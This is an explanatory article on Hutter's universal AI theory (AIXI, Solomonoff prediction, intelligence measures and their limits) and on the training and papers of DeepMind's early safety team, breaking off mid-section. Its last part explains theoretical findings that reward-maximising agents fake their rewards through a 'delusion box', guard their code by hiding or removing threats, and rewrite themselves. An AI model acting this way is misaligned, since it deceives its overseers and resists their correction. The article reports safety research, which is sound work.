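# Universal AI theory and DeepMind's early safety team

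## What is universal AI, and who developed it?

Universal artificial intelligence, or universal AI, is a mathematical theory of an ideal learning agent that could learn to act well in any world a computer can simulate, starting with no knowledge of that world. Marcus Hutter published the first version in 2000 while working at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland. He has since extended it with students and colleagues at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. The theory centres on an agent named AIXI, which no computer can run. Hutter proposed AIXI as an exact statement of what AI research is trying to build, much as perfect play defines the aim of a chess program although nobody can compute it.

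Shane Legg, who took his doctorate under Hutter, co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and several of the first people to work on safety there also came from the small field of universal AI. They were used to asking what a perfect reward-maximiser would do and then proving the answer, so their safety work is hard to follow without some understanding of that agent.

### Agents, rewards and policies

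Universal AI uses the setting of reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns to act in ways that get it more reward. At each turn, the agent sends an action to its environment, which then returns an observation, such as a camera image or the position on a chessboard, and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The actions, observations and rewards so far make up the history, and a policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from that history.

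Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the scheme with a game. Someone tosses two fifty-cent coins, and the player guesses how many heads will show and keeps the dollar if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, a player who counts the results will find a better guess. The rewards alone define the task. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, concluded that in practice people will eventually act as the environment, and that they want to "dictate what is good and what is wrong".

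An instruction to maximise reward must also specify how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent has earned 90 and the explorer 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640 and stays ahead from then on. Discounting is the usual way to settle such comparisons. It multiplies a reward $i$ steps away by $\gamma^i$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away counts as 0.42, and the same reward a hundred steps away counts as about 0.004. An agent with this $\gamma$ plans roughly $1/(1-\gamma) = 20$ steps ahead. A policy's value is its expected total discounted reward.

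RL methods also differ in which policy's value they learn. For example, an agent might take the action it thinks best nine times in ten and act at random the tenth time to explore. An on-policy method learns the value of what the agent does, including the random actions. An off-policy method can learn the value of the best behaviour, without random actions, even while the agent keeps exploring. If the agent has to walk beside a cliff, on-policy learning will favour a path well back from the edge, because a random step could take the agent over the cliff, whereas off-policy learning will rate the short path along the edge highest.

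### Prediction by weighing programs

To plan, an agent has to predict what its actions will cause, and Hutter based this prediction on work that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In the ANU doctoral thesis *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) uses the digits 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9 to show why prediction needs more than data. Both π and the fraction 355/113 begin with these digits. The next digit is 2 in both, but the one after that is 6 in π and 9 in the fraction. Infinitely many other rules fit the same six digits and continue in every possible way.

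Solomonoff treated each rule as a computer program. Fix a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program; an ordinary programming language would also do. Keep every program whose output begins with the data, however odd it looks. Then give a program $p$ that is $\ell(p)$ bits long the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so that each extra bit halves the weight. The total weight behind some data $x$ is

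$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $x*$ means any output that starts with $x$. This is also the chance that the machine would print $x$ if someone wrote its program by tossing a coin for each bit. The shortest program dominates the sum, and its length has a name of its own, the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it.

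Learning then only requires discarding, as each new digit arrives, the programs that would have printed a different one. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, applied to hypotheses that each make a definite prediction. Solomonoff proved that the method learns quickly from any source of data with a computable probability distribution $\mu$. The expected squared errors, summed over an infinite sequence of bits, total at most $K(\mu)\ln 2/2$. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this limit is about 347.

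### The AIXI equation

A predictor only watches. Hutter's step was to let the programs take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards in return, so that each program becomes a candidate for the world the agent is in. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the resulting agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

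The formula is easiest to read from the right. Here $q$ is a program representing one candidate world, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum includes only the programs that print exactly the observations $o_1$ to $o_m$ and rewards $r_1$ to $r_m$ when run on the universal machine $U$ with the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ as input. Cycles before the present cycle $k$ have already happened, so this condition excludes every program that disagrees with the history. Adding the weights of the remaining programs gives the probability of one particular future, up to a constant factor that does not affect the choice of action.

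The square bracket holds the total reward that future would bring from now until the agent's last cycle, $m$. To its left, sums and maximisations alternate. Each sum averages over what the environment might return in a cycle, and each "max" picks the best action for the next one. They alternate because the agent will see $o_k$ and $r_k$ before it chooses $a_{k+1}$, so its choice can depend on them. The "arg max" at the front returns the best action itself, whereas "max" would return that action's expected reward.

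A toy case with invented numbers shows the parts at work. An agent faces a left and a right lever, and only three programs are in the running:

| World | Program length | Weight | Left lever | Right lever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dull | 2 bits | 1/4 | always pays 0.5 | never pays |
| Rich | 3 bits | 1/8 | always pays 0.5 | always pays 1 |
| Trap | 3 bits | 1/8 | pays 0.5 until the agent touches the right lever, then never again | never pays |

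If we leave Trap out at first, Dull has probability 2/3 and Rich 1/3. With one cycle to live, the agent should pull left, which earns a certain 0.5, while pulling right earns 1/3 on average. With three cycles to live, pulling left every time earns 1.5. If the agent pulls right first and earns 1, it rules out Dull and keeps pulling right for a total of 3. If it earns 0, it rules out Rich and pulls left twice for a total of 1. The expected total is 5/3, so the agent pulls right first. It explores without a separate rule for exploration because the expected total already includes the value of what it learns.

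With Trap included again, the probabilities are 1/2 for Dull and 1/4 each for Rich and Trap. Over $m$ cycles, the expected reward from trying the right lever first is $m/4$ from Rich, $(m-1)/4$ from Dull and nothing from Trap, for a total of $m/2 - 1/4$. Staying on the left gives $m/2$, so the agent never tries the right lever, however long it lives. Because the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 in all three worlds, the agent's observations never change the probabilities. If the real world is Rich, the agent misses half the available reward for its whole life, even though it predicts the results of its own actions perfectly.

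### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned the same ingredients into a measure. Their informal definition of intelligence, distilled from dozens of earlier ones, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $V^\pi_\mu$ is its expected total reward in environment $\mu$. The sum runs over $E$, the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so the definition needs no discount rate. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. Each environment's rewards define a goal, so the measure averages over tasks as well as worlds.

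The resulting ranking is roughly what one would want at the low end. An agent that acts at random scores poorly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, since it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action paid off after which observation. A learner that plans two steps ahead scores higher still. It will give up a small reward at the bottom of a playground slide to climb up and collect a larger one on the way down. AIXI has the highest score by construction, and *From AGI to ASI (2026)* still uses it as the upper bound on machine intelligence.

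Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program computes $K$. Legg and Veness (2011) estimated it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* by sampling programs at random in a language with eight symbols and averaging an agent's performance over them.

### Limits of AIXI

AIXI is uncomputable. As usually defined, it is not even limit-computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action. Hutter had called it limit-computable in a 2012 survey, but he and Jan Leike, then his student, showed otherwise in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015). They also showed that a version that accepts slightly less than the best reward is limit-computable. Hutter's AIXI*tl* is computable because it considers only programs of up to $l$ bits that run for up to $t$ steps, but it needs computing time on the order of $t\cdot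 2^l$. For programs of just 100 bits, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$. More practical approximations are less general. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, considers only worlds in which the next observation depends on a short stretch of recent history, and plans by sampling possible futures. It learned noughts and crosses, a simple poker game and a version of Pac-Man without being told the rules.

The dependence on the universal machine is a more serious problem for the theory's claims. For Solomonoff's predictor, changing the machine adds only a constant to the bound on its errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that nothing similar holds for AIXI. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. They take any computable policy $\pi$, even a foolish one, and a small number $\varepsilon$. They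 then build a machine that gives a high weight to a world that looks ordinary as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever once it departs. While the agent follows $\pi$, that world and an ordinary one produce the same observations, so its probability stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Departing from $\pi$ is therefore worth less than $\varepsilon$, and AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. They call this a dogmatic prior, and it generalises the Trap world of the toy case. With such a prior, AIXI could keep predicting only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, although tossing a coin would get half.

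The measure of intelligence has the same problem. AIXI gets the top score with one choice of machine and scores near the bottom with another, while "do nothing" comes close to the top. An older claim in AIXI's favour is that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But this is true of every policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory". They also say that machines like theirs are unnatural, so their result doesn't settle whether an ordinary choice would cause these problems. However, no one has found a criterion for a natural machine, and requiring a short translation between the machine and a reference machine only raises the same question about the reference machine.

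A related weakness is that AIXI is not always asymptotically optimal, meaning that its expected future reward does not always approach the best possible over time. Laurent Orseau proved this for some computable environments in his 2010 paper *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. Legg and Hutter had written in 2007 that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. That holds for some narrower classes of environment, but not for the class of all computable ones. The abstract of the 2024 textbook, which describes AIXI as learning "to act optimally in unknown environments", needs the same qualification. AIXI does learn the value of its own policy, as in the toy case, but this on-policy guarantee does not cover actions it never tries.

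Adding exploration fixes this. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) distinguished strong asymptotic optimality, in which the shortfall itself goes to zero, from the weak form, in which only its average over time does. They proved the strong form unattainable and the weak one attainable for some ways of discounting. According to Catt, the impossibility applies only to deterministic agents, and an agent named Inq, which explores at random times and goes where it expects to learn most, does reach the strong form. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites Thompson sampling as another cure for AIXI's shortfall. The agent draws one candidate world at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if that world were real, and draws again. Exploration is risky, though, because an agent that must try everything will sooner or later try something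 that disables it.

Finally, AIXI is separate from the world it models. Hutter's 2003 diagram shows the agent and environment as two machines that exchange symbols on shared tapes, and neither can reach the other's working memory. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but is not a character in the game. A robot or a computer program, however, is made of the same stuff as its surroundings, which can damage it, copy it or switch it off. AIXI also cannot learn that it is part of the world, because it considers only computable worlds and is itself uncomputable.

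Researchers have tried to make the agent part of the world it reasons about. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined the obvious approach, a variant that predicts its own actions along with its observations, as if one program produced both. In a world that echoes each action back, some sequences of actions keep this agent from ever settling on that rule. Wyeth and Hutter had to choose those sequences adversarially, and the agent might never produce them itself. They prefer a construction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, which gives the agent and its candidate worlds access to the same imaginary device, a "reflective oracle", so that the agent can reason about itself. That version still assumes unlimited computing power.

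### Hutter's group

Hutter developed much of the theory at IDSIA, where he wrote the first report on AIXI in 2000 and a long introduction in 2003, and did most of the work behind his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Legg joined him there as a doctoral student. They based their intelligence measure on an ordering of agents that Hutter had defined for AIXI, and published a short account of it in 2005 and the full paper in 2007. The 2007 paper lists Legg at IDSIA and Hutter at ANU. Legg's 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, put the measure in its philosophical context and won an award. By 2011, when he and Veness published their approximation of the measure, he listed DeepMind as his affiliation.

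Much of the critical work comes from the ANU years. Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis dealt with the optimality of general agents, Leike's 2016 thesis with which notions of optimality hold up, and Tom Everitt's 2018 thesis with safety. To the group's credit, Hutter, who invented AIXI, co-authored the most damaging result about it. Orseau, who was not Hutter's student, worked on the same questions and wrote with both Lattimore and Hutter.

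Hutter, Quarel and Catt present the current form of the theory in their 500-page textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It adds two decades of results to a much gentler account of the background, and includes working approximations that readers can program. It also covers the safety of advanced AI, and Legg is among its endorsers. In a thesis that adapts the textbook's opening chapter, Catt explains that safety is included because AIXI can serve as a model of how a highly capable AI would act, which allows safety problems to be stated exactly. Later work includes *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with more general goals, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which describes an agent that predicts its own future reward directly, without first modelling the world.

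## Who was on DeepMind's early safety team, and where did they train?

About half of DeepMind's early safety researchers came from universal AI. Marcus Hutter supervised the doctorates of three of them, Shane Legg, Jan Leike and Tom Everitt, and was already writing with a fourth, Laurent Orseau, before Orseau joined the company. The rest had no such connection. Victoria Krakovna and Pedro Ortega, hired at the same time as Leike, came from statistics and machine learning. The researchers with a link to Hutter wrote more than their share of the team's papers, so the claim that the team came largely from his theory is more accurate for its papers than for its members.

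### The members

It is unclear when the team began. Business Insider reported in November 2016 that Krakovna, Leike and Ortega had joined an AI safety group at DeepMind, but could not find out when the company had formed it. DeepMind's safety work is older than those hires. In June 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley non-profit behind the reflective oracle, announced a safety paper from DeepMind. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Orseau, by then a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote it with Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). According to TIME, Legg led the technical safety team while also serving as chief scientist.

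| Person | Joined DeepMind | Doctoral training | Link to Hutter before joining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shane Legg | 2010, as co-founder | IDSIA, Lugano (thesis 2008) | Doctoral student |
| Laurent Orseau | Between September 2013 and June 2016 | France (doctorate 2007) | Co-author |
| Jan Leike | November 2016 | ANU (thesis 2016) | Doctoral student |
| Victoria Krakovna | November 2016 | Statistics, Harvard | None |
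| Pedro Ortega | November 2016 | Machine learning, Cambridge | None |
| Miljan Martic | By 2017 | Not known | None |
| Tom Everitt | After May 2018 | ANU (thesis 2018) | Doctoral student |
| Ramana Kumar | By 2019 | Cambridge | None |
| Marcus Hutter | 2019 | Physics, LMU Munich | – |

Hutter moved to DeepMind as a senior researcher near the end of the period and co-wrote only one of the team's main papers. Excluding him, four of the eight had a link to him.

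Only two of the four, Leike and Everitt, trained at ANU. Legg earned his doctorate at IDSIA in Lugano, Switzerland. He was a software engineer when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. TIME reports that this led him to return to university, and he started at IDSIA in 2003. He met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London, and they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman the next year.

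Orseau came to universal AI on his own. He studied in Rennes, finished his doctorate in 2007 and then taught at AgroParisTech in Paris. He and Mark Ring used agents modelled on AIXI to study what happens when an agent can reach its own reward signal, or when its surroundings can rewrite its memory. In MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), he says he is finishing a paper with Hutter and Tor Lattimore, then Hutter's student, about an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward. That paper is his link to Hutter in the table. Orseau was as committed to the theory as any of Hutter's students, and told MIRI that people who didn't see what an achievement AIXI was couldn't seriously hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any cognitive task a person can.

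Leike found the theory by reading online. He had studied at Freiburg, according to Wikipedia's *Jan Leike*, and was working on software verification for his master's degree when he became interested in AGI and its safety around 2012. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he says it was unclear at the time how anyone would build AGI, so he wanted a general subject that would not become outdated. His thesis includes the result that AIXI's optimality depends on the choice of universal machine.

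Krakovna's route did not involve AIXI. Her Harvard thesis was about building statistical models that people can interpret. As a graduate student she got involved in the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in clear reasoning and, in many cases, in the long-term dangers of AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, she says this convinced her of the importance of AI safety. She later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, with the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others. Organising its events brought her into contact with AI researchers, which led her to move her thesis closer to machine learning.

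"None" is a little misleading for Ortega. His *CV and Bio* lists Zoubin Ghahramani as his doctoral supervisor at Cambridge, followed by postdoctoral posts there and at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. But he used tools from information theory and statistical mechanics to study the formal principles of intelligent systems, especially how an agent with limited resources should make a series of decisions. Hutter was studying a related question about an agent with unlimited resources. Still, they had no joint papers when Ortega joined, and a rule that counted related interests would be hard to apply consistently.

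Kumar was closer to MIRI than to Hutter. As a doctoral student at Cambridge, he worked with software that checks mathematical proofs. *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Kumar, 2016) describes a project for which the Future of Life Institute recommended $36,750. It concerned an agent that improves its own program and should accept a change only if it can prove that the new version will act safely. The obstacle is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no sufficiently strong and consistent proof system can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so if the agent cannot rule out that its proof system is inconsistent, its successor's proof that an action is safe does not establish that the action is safe. Researchers had found ways around the problem on paper, and Kumar proposed to build them in software.

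Little is on record about Martic's training. He co-wrote three of the team's main papers, all of them with Leike.

By December 2019 the technical AGI safety team had roughly three parts. According to Leike's interview with the Future of Life Institute, one studied incentives in theory, a second analysed the behaviour and inner workings of existing agents, and the third, which he led, worked on getting agents to follow a user's intentions. Leike had studied under Hutter. Ortega, who had no link to Hutter, led another part, which he calls the Safety Analysis Team.

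### Counting the authors

Any list of members depends on whom one counts as a member, and author lists are easier to check. Eight papers cover most of what the team is known for between 2016 and 2019:

- *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), on stopping an agent without affecting what it learns;
- *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), on rewards that misstate how well the agent is doing;
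- *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) and *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* (2018), on training agents from human judgements;
- *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018), a research plan based on that method;
- *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments;
- *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), which draws proposed safety schemes as graphs;
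- *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which circulated from 2019 and appeared in a journal in 2021.

ML Anthology's *Legg, Shane*, Leike's publication list and the website of the Causal Incentives Working Group, a research group Everitt co-founded, show who wrote most of the papers. An author counts as linked if Hutter supervised their doctorate or wrote with them before they joined DeepMind, and Hutter himself also counts.

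| Paper | Linked authors | Other authors | Linked share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safely Interruptible Agents | Orseau | Armstrong | 1 of 2 |
| Corrupted Reward Channel | Everitt, Orseau, Legg | Krakovna | 3 of 4 |
| Human Preferences | Leike, Legg | Christiano, Brown, Martic, Amodei | 2 of 6 |
| AI Safety Gridworlds | Leike, Everitt, Orseau, Legg | Martic, Krakovna, Ortega, Lefrancq | 4 of 8 |
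| Preferences in Atari | Leike, Legg | Ibarz, Pohlen, Irving, Amodei | 2 of 6 |
| Reward Modeling | Leike, Everitt, Legg | Krueger, Martic, Maini | 3 of 6 |
| Safety Frameworks | Everitt, Legg | Kumar, Krakovna | 2 of 4 |
| Reward Tampering | Everitt, Hutter | Kumar, Krakovna | 2 of 4 |
| Total | | | 19 of 40 |

Linked authors fill 19 of the 40 author places (48%). All eight papers have at least one linked author, and six have a linked first author.

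The share is much lower when counted by person. The 40 places belong to 19 people, five of whom had a link: Legg, Everitt, Leike, Orseau and Hutter. The table also includes five outside collaborators. Armstrong was at FHI, and Paul Christiano, Tom Brown, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei worked on the two papers on human preferences through a joint project with OpenAI. Excluding these collaborators, the linked authors are 5 of 14 people (36%) but fill 19 of 34 places (56%).

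The answer also depends on whether we count Legg. He is an author of six of the eight papers, as one might expect of the team's leader, and he was there because he founded the company. If we leave out both him and the outside collaborators, the linked share of author places falls to 13 of 28, or 46%. If we keep Legg but count only Hutter's doctoral students as linked, which excludes Orseau and Hutter himself, the share is 15 of 34, or 44%. None of these counts supports "largely" if it means a clear majority. They do support the weaker claim that a small number of people from universal AI led much of the team's published work. Everitt is an author of five of the papers and first author of three. Among the people with no link, Krakovna is on the most papers, with four.

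### Routes into the team

In 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, hired Leike as a machine learning research fellow. He stayed about six months before moving to DeepMind. The two organisations were already close. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* describes weekly meetings between their researchers and monthly seminars on technical AI safety, which alternated between Oxford and London. Orseau presented his work on models of agents at one of the seminars. The best-known product of the collaboration was Orseau and Armstrong's paper on interruption, which more than a hundred media articles mentioned.

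Leike also had a tie to DeepMind through Hutter's group. In 2016 he won a best student paper award for a proof that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in general environments. His co-authors were Hutter, Lattimore (by then at the University of Alberta) and Orseau (at DeepMind). By 2019 all four worked at DeepMind.

More than a year after Leike's move, Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, still introduced him as a research associate at FHI in Oxford. David Krueger, an outside consultant to FHI in 2016, wrote a paper that year with Leike and two others about agents that incur a penalty whenever they observe their rewards. He also co-wrote the 2018 paper on reward modelling with Leike.

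MIRI was mainly a meeting place. It ran a 22-day colloquium with FHI in Berkeley in May and June 2016, which drew over fifty people from 25 institutions. Leike gave a talk there on general reinforcement learning, and Kumar lists the event among the workshops he took part in. MIRI (2016) also reported that one of its MIRIx workshops had led to a paper from Hutter's group on agents that can rewrite their own policy or goals.

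Leike's most substantial work with MIRI was *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, which he wrote with its research fellows Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein. The problem, which MIRI (2016) called a longstanding one in game theory, arises when several learning agents share a world. An agent that predicts its rival by weighing hypotheses will do well only if the rival's actual strategy is among them, which is the "grain of truth". AIXI lacks this when it faces a copy of itself, because the copy is not computable. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to define a class of worlds that includes agents of the same kind. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that such agents eventually learn to predict one another and reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone.

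Ryan Carey joined MIRI's machine learning group as an assistant research fellow in September 2016, and later worked at FHI and at DeepMind. In late 2020 he and Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group, which brought together researchers from Oxford, DeepMind and the University of Toronto.

Everitt got to know the team by writing papers with it. In 2017, while still Hutter's student in Canberra, he was first author of a paper on corrupted rewards with Krakovna, Orseau and Legg, and he co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* with seven others. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), a survey of the field's problems and proposed solutions, still listed him at ANU in May 2018. The three thanked Kumar for his comments, a year before Everitt and Kumar published together at DeepMind. ANU's record of the reward-tampering paper by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues still lists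 Everitt and Hutter at ANU, and Kumar and Krakovna at DeepMind.

These routes overlapped a good deal. The same few dozen people met at the same workshops and read each other's drafts, so someone could come both from Hutter's group and through FHI or MIRI, as Leike did. Even the people with no link to Hutter, such as Krakovna and Kumar, already knew the small community that took AGI seriously, and Legg also tested for that attitude in job interviews.

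### Hutter's circle elsewhere at DeepMind

DeepMind also employed researchers from universal AI who did not work on safety. Joel Veness, who helped build the MC-AIXI-CTW approximation, received his doctorate from the University of New South Wales in 2011. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Marcus Hutter* lists him as Hutter's only student, omitting Legg, Leike and Everitt. At DeepMind, Veness co-wrote the 2015 *Nature* paper on DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. Lattimore works on the theory of learning from trial and error, and he, Orseau and Legg wrote a 2017 paper on combining the forecasts of several experts. Peter Sunehag, who had worked with Hutter at ANU, also moved to DeepMind.

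Several of them still publish together. *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter* lists *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024), which Hutter wrote with Orseau, Veness, Elliot Catt (a younger student of his) and eight others. The paper treats large language models as compression programs. This idea is closely related to Solomonoff's, since a good predictor of the next symbol can also be used to store a text in fewer bits.

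People with a link to Hutter made up about half of the safety team, but only a tiny fraction of the hundreds of researchers DeepMind employed by the late 2010s. Legg may have recruited people he knew from universal AI for all kinds of work, in which case their presence on the safety team may partly reflect his contacts rather than any special fit between the theory and safety. But his contacts alone would not explain why they were so much more common on that team than at DeepMind overall. A shared interest in what a very capable agent would do might explain it.

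### Where they work in 2026

Of the three researchers DeepMind hired in November 2016, only Krakovna still works there. *Victoria Krakovna*, a profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists her on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team. She now studies whether models scheme against their developers, partly with honeypots, staged situations that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved.

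Leike left for OpenAI in early 2021, after four years at DeepMind, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever began co-leading a team that aimed to work out how to align superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike moved to Anthropic in May 2024 and co-leads its Alignment Science team. Ortega writes in *Pedro A. Ortega* that after DeepMind he was vice-president of research at Kosen Labs, and that he has since founded Daios, an AGI start-up.

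Everitt has continued his work on causal models of incentives as a research scientist at DeepMind. Orseau published papers until at least 2025, mostly on search and prediction. Kumar co-wrote a 2024 study of how to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

Hutter is still at DeepMind, and *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* describes him as a senior researcher there and an honorary professor at ANU. Legg, who finished his thesis under Hutter's supervision in 2008, recruited him in 2019. Legg became Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist in 2023, when DeepMind merged with Google Brain. In September 2026 he also became managing editor of the new DeepMind Institute, which publishes research on how AGI might affect society. According to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026), he leads the institute with Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika.

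## Which safety problems did the theorists find first?

By the time DeepMind hired Krakovna, Leike and Ortega in November 2016, researchers in universal AI had worked out how an ideal agent might fake its rewards or rewrite its own goals, and when it would seek its own death. They started from AIXI or a similar agent, gave it an ability that a real machine would have, and calculated which actions would earn it the most reward.

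### The delusion box

A robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will soon learn to turn in circles. Mark Ring, then at IDSIA, and Orseau expected capable agents to find much better shortcuts, because an agent that can change its surroundings can also change its own inputs. In their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, they modelled this with an imaginary device called the delusion box.

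Every observation passes through the box on its way from the world to the agent. With each action, the agent can supply a small program that the box applies to the observation. At first the box changes nothing. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be fairly confident that the box exists. They then compare four agents that all plan as AIXI does but differ in what they try to maximize.

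| Agent | What counts as success | Does it use the box? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a chosen goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes, to display the goal as achieved |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Yes, to make observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many candidate worlds as possible | Not consistently |

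The argument for the reward-seeking agent takes a few lines. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1, it expects at least $P$. If it leaves the box alone, it expects at most $\bar r$ when the box exists and at most 1 when it does not, or $P\bar r + (1-P)$ in total. Using the box is therefore better once

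$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that earns 0.5 on average switches by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box, and one that earns 0.9 switches by the time it is 91% sure. Greater intelligence doesn't prevent the switch, since an agent that learns about the box faster reaches the threshold sooner.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence to use the box. In Ring and Orseau's set-up, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If the box could show the goal as achieved after three steps, and actually achieving it takes ten, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. To do this, it must overwrite its view of the world, as must the prediction-seeking agent. The reward-seeking agent changes only the reward and still sees everything else. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who keeps the ability to reason.

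The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box because an observation it wrote itself cannot rule out any candidate world. Orseau told MIRI in 2013 that an agent can easily fake a reward but already knows whatever it would fake. He and Ring concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for AGI. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proved that, for some ways of weighting the future, such an agent explores its world optimally in the long run.

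That recommendation has two weaknesses. First, the 2011 agent works only in deterministic worlds. In a random one it treats noise as information, and Orseau said it might stare at a detuned television forever. He, Lattimore and Hutter later designed a version without this defect. Second, people want agents to do things besides explore. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied to Ring and Orseau in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He wanted a way to avoid self-delusion that would work for agents with all kinds of goals. He also noted that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. They had themselves labelled them "statements" and "arguments".

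In the paper's second half, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a case where the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always acts in the same way and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The original agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step as long as its code stays intact, but it gets nothing afterwards. Maximising reward then means preserving the code, so the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. A goal-seeking agent might likewise look for a safe place to use the box, which Ring and Orseau say it could find by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

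### Agents that rewrite themselves

In a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the agent rewrite its own code, which the environment could read but not change. They tested their four types of agent with an offer they called the Simpleton Gambit, in which the agent gets an extremely high reward if it turns itself into a simpleton that can never choose again. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility-maximising agent should accept a genuine offer, since no other option gives as much reward, but will do very badly if the offer is false.

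Suppose an agent expects a total reward of 60 over the rest of its life, and the offer would give it 100 if genuine and nothing if false. The agent accepts as soon as it puts the chance of a genuine offer above 60%. At 61%, it gives up every future choice despite a 39% chance of getting nothing.

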